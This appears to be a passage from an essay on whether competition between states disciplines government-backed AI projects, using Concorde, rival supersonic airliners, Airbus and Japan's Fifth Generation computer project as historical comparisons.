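| Case | Recipients | Test of results | Ending the support |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence contracts | Four developers | Performance in use | Fairly easy, but open to politics |
| Intel stake | One company | Few conditions | Intel keeps the money |
| Chinese AI developers | Many | Customers at home and abroad | Depends on each city |
| Chinese AI chips | Huawei and a few others | Sales in a protected market | Hard while export controls last |
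| European gigafactories | Seven centres with many users | Mostly computing capacity | Hard once the centres exist |

### Rivalry between states as selection

Defenders of state support can reply that governments have competitors too. If an American project wastes money, China may pull ahead, and American voters and generals will notice. Trump told TIME (2026) that the United States was "winning against the world by a lot" in AI and that he wanted this to continue.

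States rarely disappear, but competition between them could still improve their AI projects. Competition improved concrete plants and iron ore mines mostly by changing the ones that stayed open. Rivalry between states could work the same way if a government that fell behind reformed or replaced its project.

Very few states can afford to compete at the frontier of AI, so few approaches get tried. Suppose each approach to a technical problem has a 30% chance of working, independently of the others. If ten companies each try a different approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%. If two states each back a different approach, the chance is 51%, and if the second state copies the first, it falls to 30%. Copying can spread a good method without any project having to close, but states often copy a rival's project before they know whether it works.

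Feedback can also be slow. Anyone can compare two AI models within days of their release, but a chip factory takes years to build, and the military value of an AI system may stay unclear unless there is a war.

Governments also judge success differently than customers do. A Chinese chip that is slower than Nvidia's can still be a success if the government's aim is to manage without Nvidia. That aim may be sensible, but it means that competition between states selects for independence from foreign suppliers rather than efficiency.

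Rivalry between states can protect companies from foreign competitors. American export controls shield Huawei from competition with Nvidia, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contracts would shield American developers. A government will also find it harder to let a national company fail if the failure would help a rival state. So a race between states could push AI companies to move fast, a concern raised in the evolutionary arguments, while removing much of the pressure to spend money well.

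### Supersonic airliners and the Fifth Generation

Supersonic airliners show that competition between states can be slow to end a bad project. Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build Concorde together. In June 1963, a day after the airline Pan Am said it had reserved six Concordes, President Kennedy announced an American supersonic airliner. The Soviet Union approved its own, the Tupolev Tu-144, that summer. Four governments had backed much the same idea before anyone had shown that airlines could make money from it.

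The treaty between Britain and France to build Concorde had no clause that let either country withdraw. A new British government wanted to cancel the project in 1964, but its lawyers warned that France could sue for heavy damages. Officials had first expected development to cost £150 million to £170 million. It eventually cost over £1 billion, partly because of inflation.

Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973. Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned, bought it, and just 14 aircraft entered airline service. The British government kept paying for technical support until 1984, 11 years after the two American airlines pulled out. Concorde flew until 2003.

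The rival projects ended sooner. The US Congress stopped funding the American airliner in 1971, before a prototype had flown, because of worries about cost, noise and the environment. Losing to a rival state had little to do with this domestic political decision. The United States suffered little from losing the race, since Boeing sold its slower 747 around the world. The Tu-144 made only 55 passenger flights, the last in 1978.

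Some state-backed projects have done better than Concorde. France also backed Airbus, which became one of the world's two largest makers of airliners. Airbus had to sell its aircraft to airlines that the French government did not control, while Concorde depended on two airlines owned by the governments that sponsored it.

Japan's Fifth Generation project is a closer parallel to AI. In 1982 the trade ministry began a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason by logic, using many processors at once. Britain quickly responded with the £350 million Alvey programme, and the US military with its Strategic Computing programme, on which it spent about $1 billion over a decade. The Japanese project cost over $400 million and produced working machines, but few customers wanted them because ordinary computers had improved so fast.

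The ministry ended the main project on schedule in 1992 and offered its software free to anyone, though a smaller follow-up lasted about two more years. The end date helped because nobody had to propose closing the project and take the blame. But a ten-year term would be very long for an AI project today, because ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is only four years old.
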